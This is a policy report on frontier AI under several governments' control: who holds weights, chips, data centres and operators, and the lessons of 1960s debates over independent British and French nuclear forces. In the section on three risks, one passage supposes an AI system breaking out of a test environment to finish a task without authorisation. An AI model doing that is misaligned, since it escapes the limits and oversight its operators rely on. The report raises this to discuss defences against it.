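# Frontier AI under several governments: accident, unauthorised use, coordination, and the record of independent nuclear forces

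## What does it mean for several governments to control frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These models can write software, analyse documents, find weaknesses in computer networks and carry out long tasks with little supervision. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of them. Other governments, including close allies of the United States, increasingly depend on these systems, and several would like to have their own. A government has sovereign control over an AI system if it can run, direct and stop the system without another government's consent. People disagree about whether it would be more dangerous for more governments to gain this control or for one government to keep it. Much depends on which parts of an AI system a government would need to hold to have this control, and different parties usually own those parts.

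### The parts of a frontier AI system

The four parts that matter most are the model weights, the chips, the data centres and the operators. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer produces them by running large amounts of text and other data through the model, on thousands of chips at once, and adjusting the numbers until the outputs improve. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo in favour of a joint project among countries outside the United States and China, gives projected costs of about $1.1 billion for a leading training run in 2026 and $6.6 billion for one in 2028.

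All that spending produces a file that costs almost nothing to copy. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. The chips do the arithmetic, both in training and in everyday use, and the data centres house, power and cool them. The operators run the model and decide who may log in, which tools and accounts the model can reach, and when to switch it off.

One company rarely has all four. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. A single Taiwanese firm, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

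Governments also have power over different parts of frontier AI. Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model in a Malaysian data centre on American-designed chips. China has legal authority over the developer, Malaysia has authority over the building, and the United States has some power over the chips. Under a November 2026 rule, described in Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), a supplier needs an American licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found similar splits across 47 countries and territories. Firms headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts one; for Vietnam the figures are one and four. They point out that neither a headquarters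 nor a factory establishes government control by itself.

### A ladder of control

A government can use frontier AI under five broad arrangements, which differ in who can authorise use, who can stop the system, and who can see what it does.

| Arrangement | Who can authorise use | Who can stop the system | Who can see what it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign service: staff send requests to a company's servers abroad | The company, within what its home government allows | The company or its home government; the client can stop only its own use | The company can see requests and answers; the client sees only its own |
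| Hosted foreign model: the company installs its model in the client's country | The client government, within the contract | The client, by cutting the power; the company, by withdrawing its licence or support | The client can log all use; only the company knows how it trained the model |
| National copy: the government holds the weights | The holder alone | The holder, for its own copy; nobody can recall the other copies | The holder sees all use but may know little about the training; the developer sees nothing |
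| Joint authorisation: two or more governments must each consent | All of them together | Depends on the design | All of them, if they share the logs |
| National model: trained and run at home | The home government, as far as its law binds the developer | The same | The government and the developer, from training onwards |

Older technologies show how little a client can do when a foreign provider withholds a service. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, describes how Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to Russian ships in 2022 and washed ashore because Elon Musk had decided not to activate Starlink, his satellite internet service, in the area. She also cites the satellite-imaging firm Planet Labs, which withheld pictures of Iran at the White House's request. The client's position was the same whether a company or a government made the decision.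 Gupta also worries that a provider could slow its responses, lower the model's accuracy or swap in an older model, and the client might not be able to tell.

Hosting a frontier model on its own systems does not give a government full control over it. According to Fried, in *Who Governs the Machine?*, Anthropic became the first frontier company with permission to deploy its models on classified American government networks in July 2025, and the Pentagon accepted the company's restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the Pentagon asked for unrestricted lawful use in early 2026, Anthropic refused. A foreign government would have had less leverage over the company. Gupta cites India's French-made Rafale fighters as an example of possession without control. France kept the source code, so India needs French permission to fit its own weapons to the aircraft.

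Having its own copy of the weights changes a government's position much more. The usual way to get one is to download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights. Licences may restrict use (Meta's Llama licence forbids most military applications), but the developer cannot enforce them by switching a copy off. It also cannot repair a dangerous flaw in copies that other people already run. Open models are less capable than closed ones. Abecassis and colleagues put the lag at more than six months in one passage and at three months, for certain capabilities, in another.

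Joint authorisation is the AI version of what nuclear planners call a dual key. The partners could encrypt the weights and give each government half of the key. No working example for frontier AI seems to be public. The closest is a proposal by Abecassis and colleagues for a partnership with collective governance and guaranteed access for members. Any real scheme would have to settle whether one partner can stop a running system alone, since the power to block a system from starting does not necessarily include the power to stop it. It would also have to address the risk that the partner whose data centre holds the decrypted weights might copy them.

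The order of the ladder is therefore somewhat rough. A government with half a key has less freedom to act alone than one with a downloaded copy, though it would probably be using a better system. Only a national copy or a national model gives a government full sovereign control, and even then it needs chips. If a foreign supplier turns hostile, installed chips will keep working, but replacements may not arrive.

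### Who controls what in late 2026

Computing capacity is the easiest part to count. An update of 27 October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. That leaves roughly 18% for everyone else. An investment newsletter, Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, gives yearly figures that it attributes to Epoch, with the American share of new capacity at 60 to 63% from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. If these figures are right, computing capacity is becoming more concentrated in the United States.

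Many publications, including MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), still give 75% for the United States and 15% for China. Those numbers match Epoch AI's count of May 2025, which measured the performance of large chip clusters. The October figures measure deliveries since 2022, so the difference between the two sets is not evidence of a Chinese decline.

The location of chips also understates what Chinese developers can use. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that remote access supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. Smuggling adds more. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s (a common unit for AI computing power) by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. This estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

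Most of this capacity belongs to companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that private industry's share of AI supercomputing rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The 72% figure for the United States therefore mainly reflects where companies have put their machines, and doesn't measure the US government's control over those companies.

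That control grew quickly in 2026. According to Fried, an executive order of 2 June requires American developers to give the government access to their newest models before public release. The same month, the government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and soon afterwards asked OpenAI to start the release of GPT-5.6 with a restricted group. In *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), CNBC reported in July that officials had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that it approves releases. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration has not published the framework behind it, and one of his open questions, an important one for allies,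 is whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Formal controls are softer. The vice president has praised working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In an accord of September 2026, the companies promised to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, and an independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027. President Trump called the accord morally binding. A senior defence official has also threatened to use export controls against uncooperative companies, in an interview for The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

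The US government seems good at stopping a model, less reliable at directing one, and poor at seeing what one does. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the president ordered federal agencies to drop its products and two courts reached conflicting rulings, but the company kept its restrictions. OpenAI stepped in within hours, as Gupta notes, so the government could get much of what it wanted elsewhere. The federal centre that tests frontier models has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has also stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

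China has at least seven developers of highly capable models, according to a count by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quoted by Fried. Chinese law obliges them to cooperate with the state security services on demand. But they release many of their models with open weights, and neither Beijing nor anyone else can recall a model once it is published. Hardware holds these developers back. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

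Middle powers, the states with real economic and technical weight that do not lead in frontier AI, have very little AI computing power. Abecassis and colleagues counted the equivalent of 79,000 H100s in October 2025 for the whole G7 without the United States, against 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States. These counts must cover only a small part of the world's stock, which Stanford HAI puts at 17.1 million, so the ratio of about one to fourteen between the rest of the G7 and the United States is more useful than the absolute numbers. In a chart by Dror Poleg, drawn from Epoch's database of notable models and updated in August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models. India, for example, depends on other countries for its computing power. Gupta reports that 90% of its AI computing runs on American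 servers and that all 38,000 chips in its national programme are foreign. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities individually, though together they could keep some real choice.

If "several governments" means those with sovereign control of a system at the frontier, at most two qualify today, and the American case is subject to the qualifications above. If a capable open-weight model some months behind the frontier also counts, any government with a decent data centre can qualify.

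### Three risks that are easy to confuse

Warnings about more governments holding such systems usually mix three different dangers.

An accident is harm that nobody intended. For example, a grid operator might let an AI system balance the electricity supply in a heatwave, and the system might cut off a district with a hospital because the operator never told it about the hospital.

Unauthorised use is deliberate harm by someone acting without authority. For example, an intelligence officer with a valid login might use the national system, without orders, to break into a foreign company's network.

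In a coordination failure, governments reach a bad joint result even though each acts sensibly and nobody makes a mistake or acts without authority. For example, two governments might each suspect that their newest models are unsafe. Each would pause if the other did, but neither can check whether the other has paused. Both keep going because pausing alone would leave them exposed.

AI makes accidents harder to distinguish from unauthorised use, since a system may itself take steps that no lawful authority approved, such as breaking out of a test environment to finish a task. It makes sense to class such steps with unauthorised use, because the defences are largely the same as those against a rogue officer. They are limits on what the system can reach and someone who watches it and can cut it off.

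This report treats accidents, unauthorised use and coordination failures separately because a remedy for one can be useless or harmful for another. Better testing prevents accidents but doesn't stop an officer with a valid login from misusing the system. Requiring a second key makes that misuse harder, but if shutting down also takes two consents, an accident may last longer. Two governments with flawless systems and obedient staff can still fail to coordinate.

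Control of frontier AI by several governments is usually compared to the nuclear forces of America's allies. Britain first tested a bomb in 1952 and France in 1960. Each built weapons it could use without the United States, although both already had an American promise of protection. American officials, most famously Defense Secretary Robert McNamara in speeches in 1962, argued that such forces made everyone less safe. Britain and France kept them anyway, so there are now more than sixty years of experience with friendly governments holding a dangerous technology under separate command.

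## What was the argument against independent nuclear forces, and was it sound?

McNamara argued against independent allied nuclear forces twice in 1962, first in secret to NATO ministers in Athens on 5 May, and then in public at a graduation ceremony in Ann Arbor, Michigan, on 16 June. The public speech was largely the Athens speech with the secrets removed. He argued that in a nuclear war the targets form a single system and restraint needs one commander. He also argued that a small force aimed at cities lacks credibility and invites a first strike, and that each new force encourages others.

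In Athens, McNamara called weak independent forces expensive, prone to obsolescence and lacking in credibility, and in Ann Arbor he added "dangerous" at the front of the list. The dangers he described were mostly deliberate acts, such as a Soviet strike on a vulnerable allied force or an ally's decision to fire alone. He said little about accidents or unauthorised use, which became central to later debates about the spread of nuclear weapons.

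This case was awkward to make at Athens because Britain already had a nuclear bomber force, which the alliance welcomed. The meeting's communiqué, reprinted in NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group* (2017), records firm assurances from the United States and Britain that their strategic forces would defend the alliance against threats too great for the forces committed to NATO. After the Ann Arbor speech, McNamara explained that he had not meant Britain, since its bombers followed a plan coordinated with the American one. That left France as the target of the argument, and France had tested bombs but did not yet have a force in service.

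### What central control was meant to achieve

The war plan McNamara inherited called for firing most of the American arsenal at military bases and cities in a single attack. In his Ann Arbor speech, published as *The No-Cities Doctrine*, McNamara (1962) proposed to treat nuclear war more like earlier wars. The United States would aim at the enemy's forces and spare its population. It would also keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet society if it had to, which would give Moscow a strong reason to spare Western cities.

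If the Soviet Union attacked NATO airfields, the United States would strike Soviet airfields and missile sites with missiles and bombers but hold in reserve the weapons that could destroy Leningrad or Kiev. Washington would then tell Moscow that Soviet cities would survive for as long as Western ones did. The reserve would be useful only while the cities it threatened were still standing, so an American president would have to be able to stop anyone from attacking them.

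In Athens, McNamara gave the ministers estimates for a hypothetical war in 1966. If the Soviet Union attacked only military targets, about 25 million Americans and somewhat fewer Europeans would die. If it attacked cities too, about 75 million Americans and 115 million Europeans would die. If restraint worked, it would therefore save more lives in Europe than in the United States.

One ally could ruin this plan by firing alone. France would have too few weapons to destroy the Soviet missile force, so it would aim at cities. If a French bomb fell on Moscow, Soviet leaders would have much less reason to spare Western cities, and they might not know or care which ally had sent it. The bomb might also kill the people Washington hoped to bargain with. This part of the argument seems right to me as far as it goes, because a strategy of sparing cities in order to bargain over them fails if an ally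 destroys them.

The claim about targets is weaker. McNamara called the target system "indivisible" because the Soviet weapons that threatened Europe and those that threatened America belonged to one enemy force. If two allies planned separately, they might both attack one base and leave another alone. But joint planning can fix that without joint ownership, as McNamara conceded when he exempted the British bombers. The French objected that even a perfectly shared target list does not settle who decides to fire, and that France might be fighting for its existence while American territory was still untouched.

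Restraint might also have failed under a single commander, because it needed Soviet cooperation. *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, a digest of McNamara's views for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, notes that the strategy depended heavily on telling potential enemies about American capabilities and intentions, in the hope that self-interest would lead them to plan in the same way. The Soviet Union had little reason to do so, because it had far fewer weapons than the United States and any it held back might be destroyed before it could use them.

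McNamara moved away from the idea. According to the introduction to *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech*, the speech caused a furor, partly because people feared that a limited nuclear war would be easier to start. He soon turned to "assured destruction", the threat to destroy Soviet society in retaliation for an attack. In a 1980s television interview, WGBH's *Nuclear vs. Conventional Deterrent in Europe*, he said that attacking only military forces had made sense for a limited period, when the United States had several thousand warheads and the Soviet Union a few hundred. He also thought no one could control nuclear operations after hundreds of warheads had exploded on American soil.

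This removes much of the original reason for central command, but not all of it, because one ally acting alone could still start a nuclear war, even if nobody can control the war once it begins.

### Could a small force deter the Soviet Union?

McNamara thought that attacking a major nuclear power's cities with a small national force would be suicide, and that attacking its military forces would barely affect the war. Many Americans agreed. Time's *The Allies After Nassau* stated as fact that Britain and France could never use their weapons against Russia without the United States unless they were willing to suffer devastating retaliation.

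The best-known French reply came from Pierre Gallois, an air force general and strategist. He held that a small country doesn't need to match a large one. It only needs to threaten more damage than its own conquest would be worth to the attacker. In symbols, an attack is unattractive if

p × D > V

where p is the attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation, D is the damage that retaliation would do, and V is the value of what the attacker hopes to win.

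A small nuclear force could deter an attack better than a large one if the attacker thought it was more likely to be used. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that conquering France is worth 30 units to Moscow. American retaliation would do 1,000 units of damage, but Moscow thinks there is only a 2% chance of it, so the expected damage is 20 and the attack looks worthwhile. French retaliation would do only 100 units of damage, but Moscow puts the chance at 50% because France is the country under attack. The expected damage is then 50, so Moscow does not attack.

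The main question is whether p would really be that high. A French president who fired after losing a province would probably lose Paris as well. In the example, French deterrence fails if Moscow puts the chance that he would fire below 30%. That threshold is higher if Soviet forces could destroy some of the French weapons on the ground or shoot them down, because this would reduce D.

Charles de Gaulle, the French president, argued that the suicide objection also applied to the American guarantee. In 1961 he asked President Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. In January 1963 he said publicly that nobody could know whether, when or how far America would use its nuclear weapons to defend Europe. If retaliation is irrational for a country that has already suffered an attack, it is even harder to expect from a country that has not. I think this reply is strong when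 the attack threatens the ally's survival, but weaker for a border war or a limited invasion, where an independent force would give a small country few options between doing nothing and risking its own destruction.

The British reply was more polite about the Americans. In a secret 1978 report on replacing Britain's Polaris missiles, the diplomat Antony Duff and the government scientist Ronald Mason relied on the idea of a second centre of decision, meaning an ally's force that its own government can use without the United States. The Ministry of Defence made the argument publicly in a 1980 paper. The ministry expressed confidence in the American guarantee, but argued that Soviet leaders might one day wrongly convince themselves that an American president would hold back. A British force would give them a further reason not to act on that belief, so the argument does not depend on the guarantee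 being false.

McNamara also worried that a small force might attract an attack. If Moscow thought there was a real chance that an ally would use its force independently, he said, it would have a reason to destroy that force first. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that such forces lacked credibility, because if Moscow were sure France would never fire, it would have no need to strike French bombers. Both claims can be true only if Moscow thinks an ally is likely enough to fire that it fears the force during a crisis, but not likely enough to deter it from entering the crisis.

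That combination is possible, and vulnerable weapons make it more likely. Bombers on a handful of airfields are an attractive target because one surprise attack can destroy them all. Submarines at sea are much less vulnerable. Britain has kept at least one missile submarine on patrol since 1969, using missiles it bought from the United States after the Americans cancelled another weapon, Skybolt. France began its own patrols a few years later. The argument about pre-emption was therefore sound for the bombers of 1962, but it became much weaker within about a decade.

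It also applied to the United States. In the WGBH interview, McNamara said the Soviet Union had feared an American first strike in the 1960s because the United States had far more warheads and some of its senior officials had talked of striking first. He thought such fears could tempt Moscow to attack early. A large, centrally commanded force that could destroy most of the enemy's weapons may therefore be more provocative than a small one that could not.

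McNamara's argument was stronger on cost and obsolescence. After the Soviet Union built missile defences around Moscow, Britain spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a programme to get its Polaris warheads through them. The American arsenal was large enough to overwhelm the same defences. A country with a small force has to keep up with every improvement in the enemy's defences or accept that it can no longer threaten some targets.

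### Would one more force encourage others?

McNamara also said that one more national force would encourage further proliferation. Of the claims in his speeches, this one most clearly concerns everyone's safety, because it would hold even if the new force were well run and its owner were a loyal ally. A British or French bomb might make other governments feel exposed or second-rate, and would make it harder for the great powers to tell them that they did not need one. People worried most about West Germany.

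The American government took the general problem of proliferation seriously. A National Intelligence Estimate, *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), assessed eight countries that might build nuclear weapons, including China, Israel, India, Japan, Sweden, Canada and Italy. Of these seven, only China, Israel and India later did. Canada, Italy and Japan, which had American protection, did not, and neither did West Germany. So the British and French examples did not lead many other allies to build their own weapons.

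McNamara was not clearly wrong. France contributed directly to Israel's nuclear weapons programme by supplying the reactor at Dimona, which became its basis. But that contribution came through exporting technology, which a government can refuse to do while keeping its own weapons. China's programme had other causes, including American nuclear threats in the 1950s and early help from the Soviet Union. We also can't tell how much the other allies' restraint depended on American pressure, which might have been weaker if Washington had welcomed the French force.

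The claim that new nuclear forces encourage others is most plausible when those forces come with technical help or signal that an existing guarantee has failed. The second condition may matter more now than it did in the 1960s. Hoell (2026), in *Second Centers of Nuclear Decisionmaking*, points out that fear of American abandonment has fuelled a debate in South Korea about building its own bomb. In the preface, the strategist Brad Roberts describes a crisis of extended deterrence, the American promise to use nuclear weapons in defence of allies. He thinks there could be a deterrence case for selective proliferation to an ally, but that it is highly debatable whether this could happen without a cascade of further proliferation.

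### What a second centre adds to deterrence

The modern case for second centres is that they complicate an enemy's decision, survive an attack, cover targets in the ally's own region, and insure against American withdrawal.

The central claim is that independent nuclear forces complicate an enemy's calculations. In Hoell's account, an enemy must consider that Britain or France might fire even if the United States or NATO hesitated. Roberts's version is that an enemy might be able to deter one nuclear-armed ally but not all of them.

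Adding a second government that decides independently makes a response to a real attack more likely, but it also makes a mistaken launch more likely. If Moscow thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington would respond to some attack and a 30% chance that London would, each deciding independently, the chance that at least one responds is 1 − (0.5 × 0.7), or 65%. If a radar wrongly reports an attack, and each government independently has a 2% chance of believing the report and firing, the chance that someone fires by mistake rises from 2% with one government to almost 4% with two. Which effect matters more depends on how often real attacks and false alarms occur, and on whether the second government would see the same faulty evidence as the first.

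Uncertainty can also frighten an enemy into attacking. In the WGBH interview, McNamara criticised the European view that deterrence works best when Soviet leaders think they face madmen. If they believed that, he said, they might strike first. I therefore think that complicating an enemy's plans is a better argument for forces that can survive an attack than for forces that must fire quickly or be destroyed.

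The second part of Hoell's account is survivability, meaning that an enemy that destroyed one ally's weapons would still face retaliation from another's. This is true, but how much it helps depends on what the enemy would already have to destroy. The United States has fourteen ballistic missile submarines, while Britain and France have four each. An enemy able to find all the American submarines at sea would probably have a good chance against the British and French ones. The British and French forces add more insurance if American weapons fail for some other reason, such as a broken chain of command in Washington.

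Another benefit could come from regional targeting, in which European forces would cover some targets in Russia and leave the United States with more weapons for a crisis in Asia. This division has become more attractive now that Washington faces two large nuclear rivals, Russia and China. But Britain can launch nuclear weapons only from submarines, and France only from submarines and aircraft, and each has a few hundred warheads against Russia's several thousand. A country with a small arsenal may also want to keep all of it for its own survival. If London and Washington divided the targets in advance, the British force would become less independent in practice, because American planners would be counting on it.

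An ally is most likely to value an independent force as a hedge against American withdrawal. France has the better hedge, because it builds its own missiles. Britain can order a launch without American permission, but it draws its Trident missiles from a shared stock in the United States and depends on American maintenance. If Washington ended that support, the British force would work for a while and then decay. A hedge could also make withdrawal more likely, since Americans who want to leave could cite it as evidence that Europe no longer needs them. According to Roberts, Hoell considers applying the second-centre idea to current circumstances problematic.

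Moscow's behaviour is some evidence that these forces count. In 1972, when the superpowers agreed to limit their missiles, the Soviet government claimed a right to more submarines if the British and French fleets grew. In 1982 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov offered to cut Soviet medium-range missiles in Europe to the number of missiles that Britain and France had. Vladimir Putin brought up the British and French arsenals again in February 2023, when he suspended Russia's participation in the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons.

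These demands suggest that Russian leaders include British and French weapons in their calculations. They are weaker evidence that those leaders expect Britain or France to fire when the United States would not. Counting allied missiles was also an easy way for the Soviet Union to ask for a larger allowance and annoy the allies, and it dropped the demand before signing the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. There is therefore little direct evidence for the crucial claim that a separate decision-maker changes what Russia would do in a crisis.

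### Whose safety, and whose control?

Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, suspected that the official arguments left out the main American concern. In "NATO's Nuclear Dilemma", a March 1963 article, he argued that Americans really feared being drawn into a nuclear war by an ally. He wanted the alliance to accept several centres of decision rather than an American monopoly, and to coordinate them politically, so that governments would agree in advance on what they might use their weapons for.

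Kissinger's point helps explain why the two sides could agree on the facts and still disagree. If a French strike could pull the United States into a war, Americans had good reason to see the French force as a danger. For a French government that doubted the American promise, the same possibility was an advantage, because it made the promise harder to escape. Central command would reduce the risk of Americans being drawn into a war they had not chosen, but it might make Europeans less safe if the Soviet Union concluded that Washington would stay out.

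McNamara's later account supports the view that influence was part of the American aim. He told WGBH that Washington had wanted "sole veto control" over the use of nuclear weapons, not sole control. He also agreed that the Europeans had been right to complain about secrecy, since the United States had not told them how many nuclear weapons it kept in Europe, where they were, or how it planned to use them. In Athens the ministers set up procedures for exchanging information about the role of nuclear weapons, but McNamara said a real solution came only in about 1967, when NATO created a nuclear planning group.

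Washington's wish for a veto doesn't discredit McNamara's argument, because a veto can be a safety measure. His warnings about pre-emption and proliferation concerned safety, and both could hold whether or not the American guarantee was reliable. The risk that an ally might fire alone was also a safety concern, although Europeans and Americans had reason to weigh it differently. His complaint about expense had more to do with influence over allied budgets. In Ann Arbor he asked the Europeans to strengthen their non-nuclear forces, and money spent on bombers could not pay for that. His demand for central direction involved both safety and influence, because it offered a real chance of limiting a war and also gave Washington the last word.

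Not all alliance members rejected that bargain. Two weeks after Athens, Ross (1962), in *Memorandum by Chief of Defense Staff Aldo Ross to Minister of Defense*, weighed the proposed terms for the Italian government, including whether to answer a Soviet nuclear attack with a weapon of equal strength. Italy had no national bomb to give up, so a voice in American planning was a gain, whereas central direction meant that France would give up a choice it was about to acquire.

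The value of that choice depended on whether an American president would fight a nuclear war for Europe, as did McNamara's plan to spare cities and the claim that allied forces were unnecessary. Yet McNamara later wrote that he had privately advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first. In the interview he said that no president he would respect would risk the loss of several million Americans by using them first, even with the enormous American superiority of 1962.

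This partly vindicates de Gaulle. NATO publicly threatened a nuclear response even to a conventional Soviet invasion of Western Europe, but McNamara privately advised against one. He argued publicly that better conventional forces could stop such an invasion, but the alliance did not yet have enough of them. In the Ann Arbor speech, he made a narrower promise, that the United States would respond to a Soviet nuclear strike on an ally as it would to one on itself. Nothing in McNamara's later account shows that this promise was false, and no Soviet or Russian leader has tested it.

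## How did the argument against independent nuclear forces fare politically?

McNamara's argument was American policy a year before he put it to the NATO ministers in Athens. On 21 April 1961 President Kennedy approved a directive on NATO that grew out of a study led by Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State. The text, printed as the State Department's *Policy Directive*, called it desirable "over the long run" for Britain to decide to "phase out of the nuclear deterrent business". The administration ruled out helping France get nuclear weapons, but was willing to discuss a joint fleet of missile ships with the Europeans later, provided that no nation owned or controlled the missiles and central command stayed intact.

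The directive called it vital that nobody but the United States could veto the use of most American nuclear weapons, and "most important" that the United States could veto the use of everyone else's in Europe. Britain was planning to buy an American missile called Skybolt. The directive said that if the United States did not need Skybolt for itself, it should not prolong the life of Britain's bombers "by this or other means".

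The policy failed with Britain and France, and in 1974 the United States joined its allies in a declaration that praised both countries' nuclear forces. But in the same period Washington stopped several other allies from building a bomb, so a patron's opposition can work.

### Skybolt and the road to Nassau

Skybolt was a ballistic missile that a bomber could launch from far outside Soviet air defences. Britain needed it because British bombers were becoming too easy to shoot down, and because it had given up its long-range missile, Blue Streak, in April 1960. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had agreed the Skybolt purchase with President Eisenhower in March 1960. According to a page of the American record transcribed by the National Security Archive (1962), Macmillan recalled that Eisenhower had wanted a base for American submarines at Holy Loch in Scotland in return. Macmillan called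 this a gentlemen's understanding and did not claim it was a legal obligation.

Most of what historians know about American thinking in the months that followed comes from a report by the political scientist Richard Neustadt. Kennedy commissioned it to find out how two close allies had misread each other so badly. In 1963 The Spectator's *Skybolt Post-Mortem* blamed ignorance on both sides: the Americans had not realised how much Britain depended on Skybolt, and the British had not seen how strong the resistance to it was in Washington.

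The first half of that is hard to accept for the American government as a whole. Neustadt, quoted by Hoell, wrote that Britain's claim to an independent deterrent was "mortgaged" to Skybolt, since the V-bombers were the only British strike force in existence or development. Some American officials saw Skybolt's cancellation as an opportunity to end that force. As the Pentagon moved towards cancelling the missile in 1962, the State Department reminded McNamara, in a letter signed by Secretary of State Dean Rusk, that this was an aim of the 1961 directive. It advised him to expect a British request for Polaris, the American submarine missile, and to refuse it. The main concern in the letter was Germany. If Britain got Polaris, it might later join forces with France, and Washington would then find it harder to hold back pressure for a German bomb. Hoell adds that Rusk may not have written the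 letter himself.

According to the abstract of *The Skybolt Missile Cancellation* (1995), the British government accused Washington of cancelling Skybolt to end the British deterrent, and the Americans replied that their reasons were purely technical and financial. The American account of the missile is plausible. McNamara told the British that he expected only 20 to 30% of the missiles to work in operation, and the United States had other weapons for the same job. But the directive gave the British good reason to be suspicious. The most likely explanation is that the Pentagon dropped a poor missile for its own reasons, while some people in the State Department hoped the cancellation would also end the British force.

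On 10 December Kennedy, Rusk, McNamara and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, went over the plan. According to The White House's *Last conversation with the President before NATO meeting of December 1962* (1962), McNamara would first go to London, make the technical case to the British defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, and offer him three alternatives. In one, Britain would continue Skybolt and pay the remaining development costs. This was unattractive to Britain because the United States had just concluded that the missile was not worth finishing.

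### What happened at Nassau

Kennedy and Macmillan met at Nassau, in the Bahamas, from 18 to 21 December. Kennedy began by improving the Skybolt offer. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1962) for 19 December records that he proposed splitting the remaining cost of about $200 million between the two countries. Britain would pay $100 million and benefit from some $450 million in American work. He also offered Hound Dog, another bomber-launched missile, which was already in American service.

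Kennedy's case for Skybolt was hard to reconcile with McNamara's claim, six months earlier, that small nuclear forces lacked credibility. Kennedy argued that the missile should be able to deter the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, because some twenty missiles in Cuba had had a deterrent effect on the United States. He had been through the Cuban missile crisis only two months before, but he was also trying to get the British to accept a missile he himself did not want, which is a reason not to read too much into the remark.

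Macmillan turned down both missiles because of their delivery times, cost and reliability, according to Hoell. Skybolt would also have been hard to justify at home, because its faults were now public. Thorneycroft complained that Parliament knew the missile would be late, expensive and unreliable. Macmillan wanted Polaris instead. He said it was simply a matter of one horse being lame while another could run, and Kennedy answered that these were two different races.

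Kennedy was right that selling Britain Polaris would do more for its deterrent than Skybolt could have. Skybolt would lose most of its value after 1970, when he expected bombers to fade out, while Polaris missiles in submarines would last much longer and be far harder to destroy. Kennedy also worried about how the French and Germans would react. If he sold Britain Polaris and refused to help France, he would confirm de Gaulle's view of America. If he helped France as well, pressure for nuclear weapons would rise in Germany, and every new nuclear power would expect American missiles. He suggested that a joint group study the question over the winter.

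The two sides disagreed most about whether Britain could take its weapons back. George Ball, Rusk's deputy, wanted a multinational force with mixed crews and no right of withdrawal. The British foreign secretary, Lord Home, thought the Europeans would vote this down, because a force could not have fifteen fingers on the trigger and nobody wanted one of them to be German. Macmillan saw no conflict between independence and joint command. He recalled that in 1940 the British army in France had served under a French general until Churchill ordered its commander to make for the Channel ports, which saved the army. Britain had been a loyal ally under joint command and had still withdrawn its army when its survival was at stake. Macmillan wanted the same arrangement for nuclear submarines.

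The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records another conversation at Nassau in which he was candid about British motives. He called the whole thing "ridiculous", since a few British submarines would add nothing to an arsenal that could already blow up the world. He said Britain wanted them partly to keep up with the Joneses, and partly because countries with a great past had to keep their dignity. Status was a large part of the British case, which made it difficult for Washington to satisfy Britain with a better promise of protection.

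Washington gave way mainly because of British domestic politics. Macmillan led Kennedy to believe that he would resign if he went home without Polaris, and the Americans feared that a Labour government would be a less reliable partner. Neustadt wrote in his report, as quoted by Hoell, that "No one wanted that." Rusk had asked that autumn whom Washington could talk to if Macmillan went, since it could not talk to de Gaulle or to the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer. Britain depended almost completely on the United States for its next weapon, but Kennedy could not exploit this without bringing down a friendly government.

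Under the agreement, the United States would sell Britain Polaris missiles without warheads, and Britain would make the warheads and build the submarines. A letter of April 1963, reprinted in Hansard (1963), restated that Britain would in return assign the submarines to NATO, and that both governments would use their best endeavours to create a multilateral NATO force.

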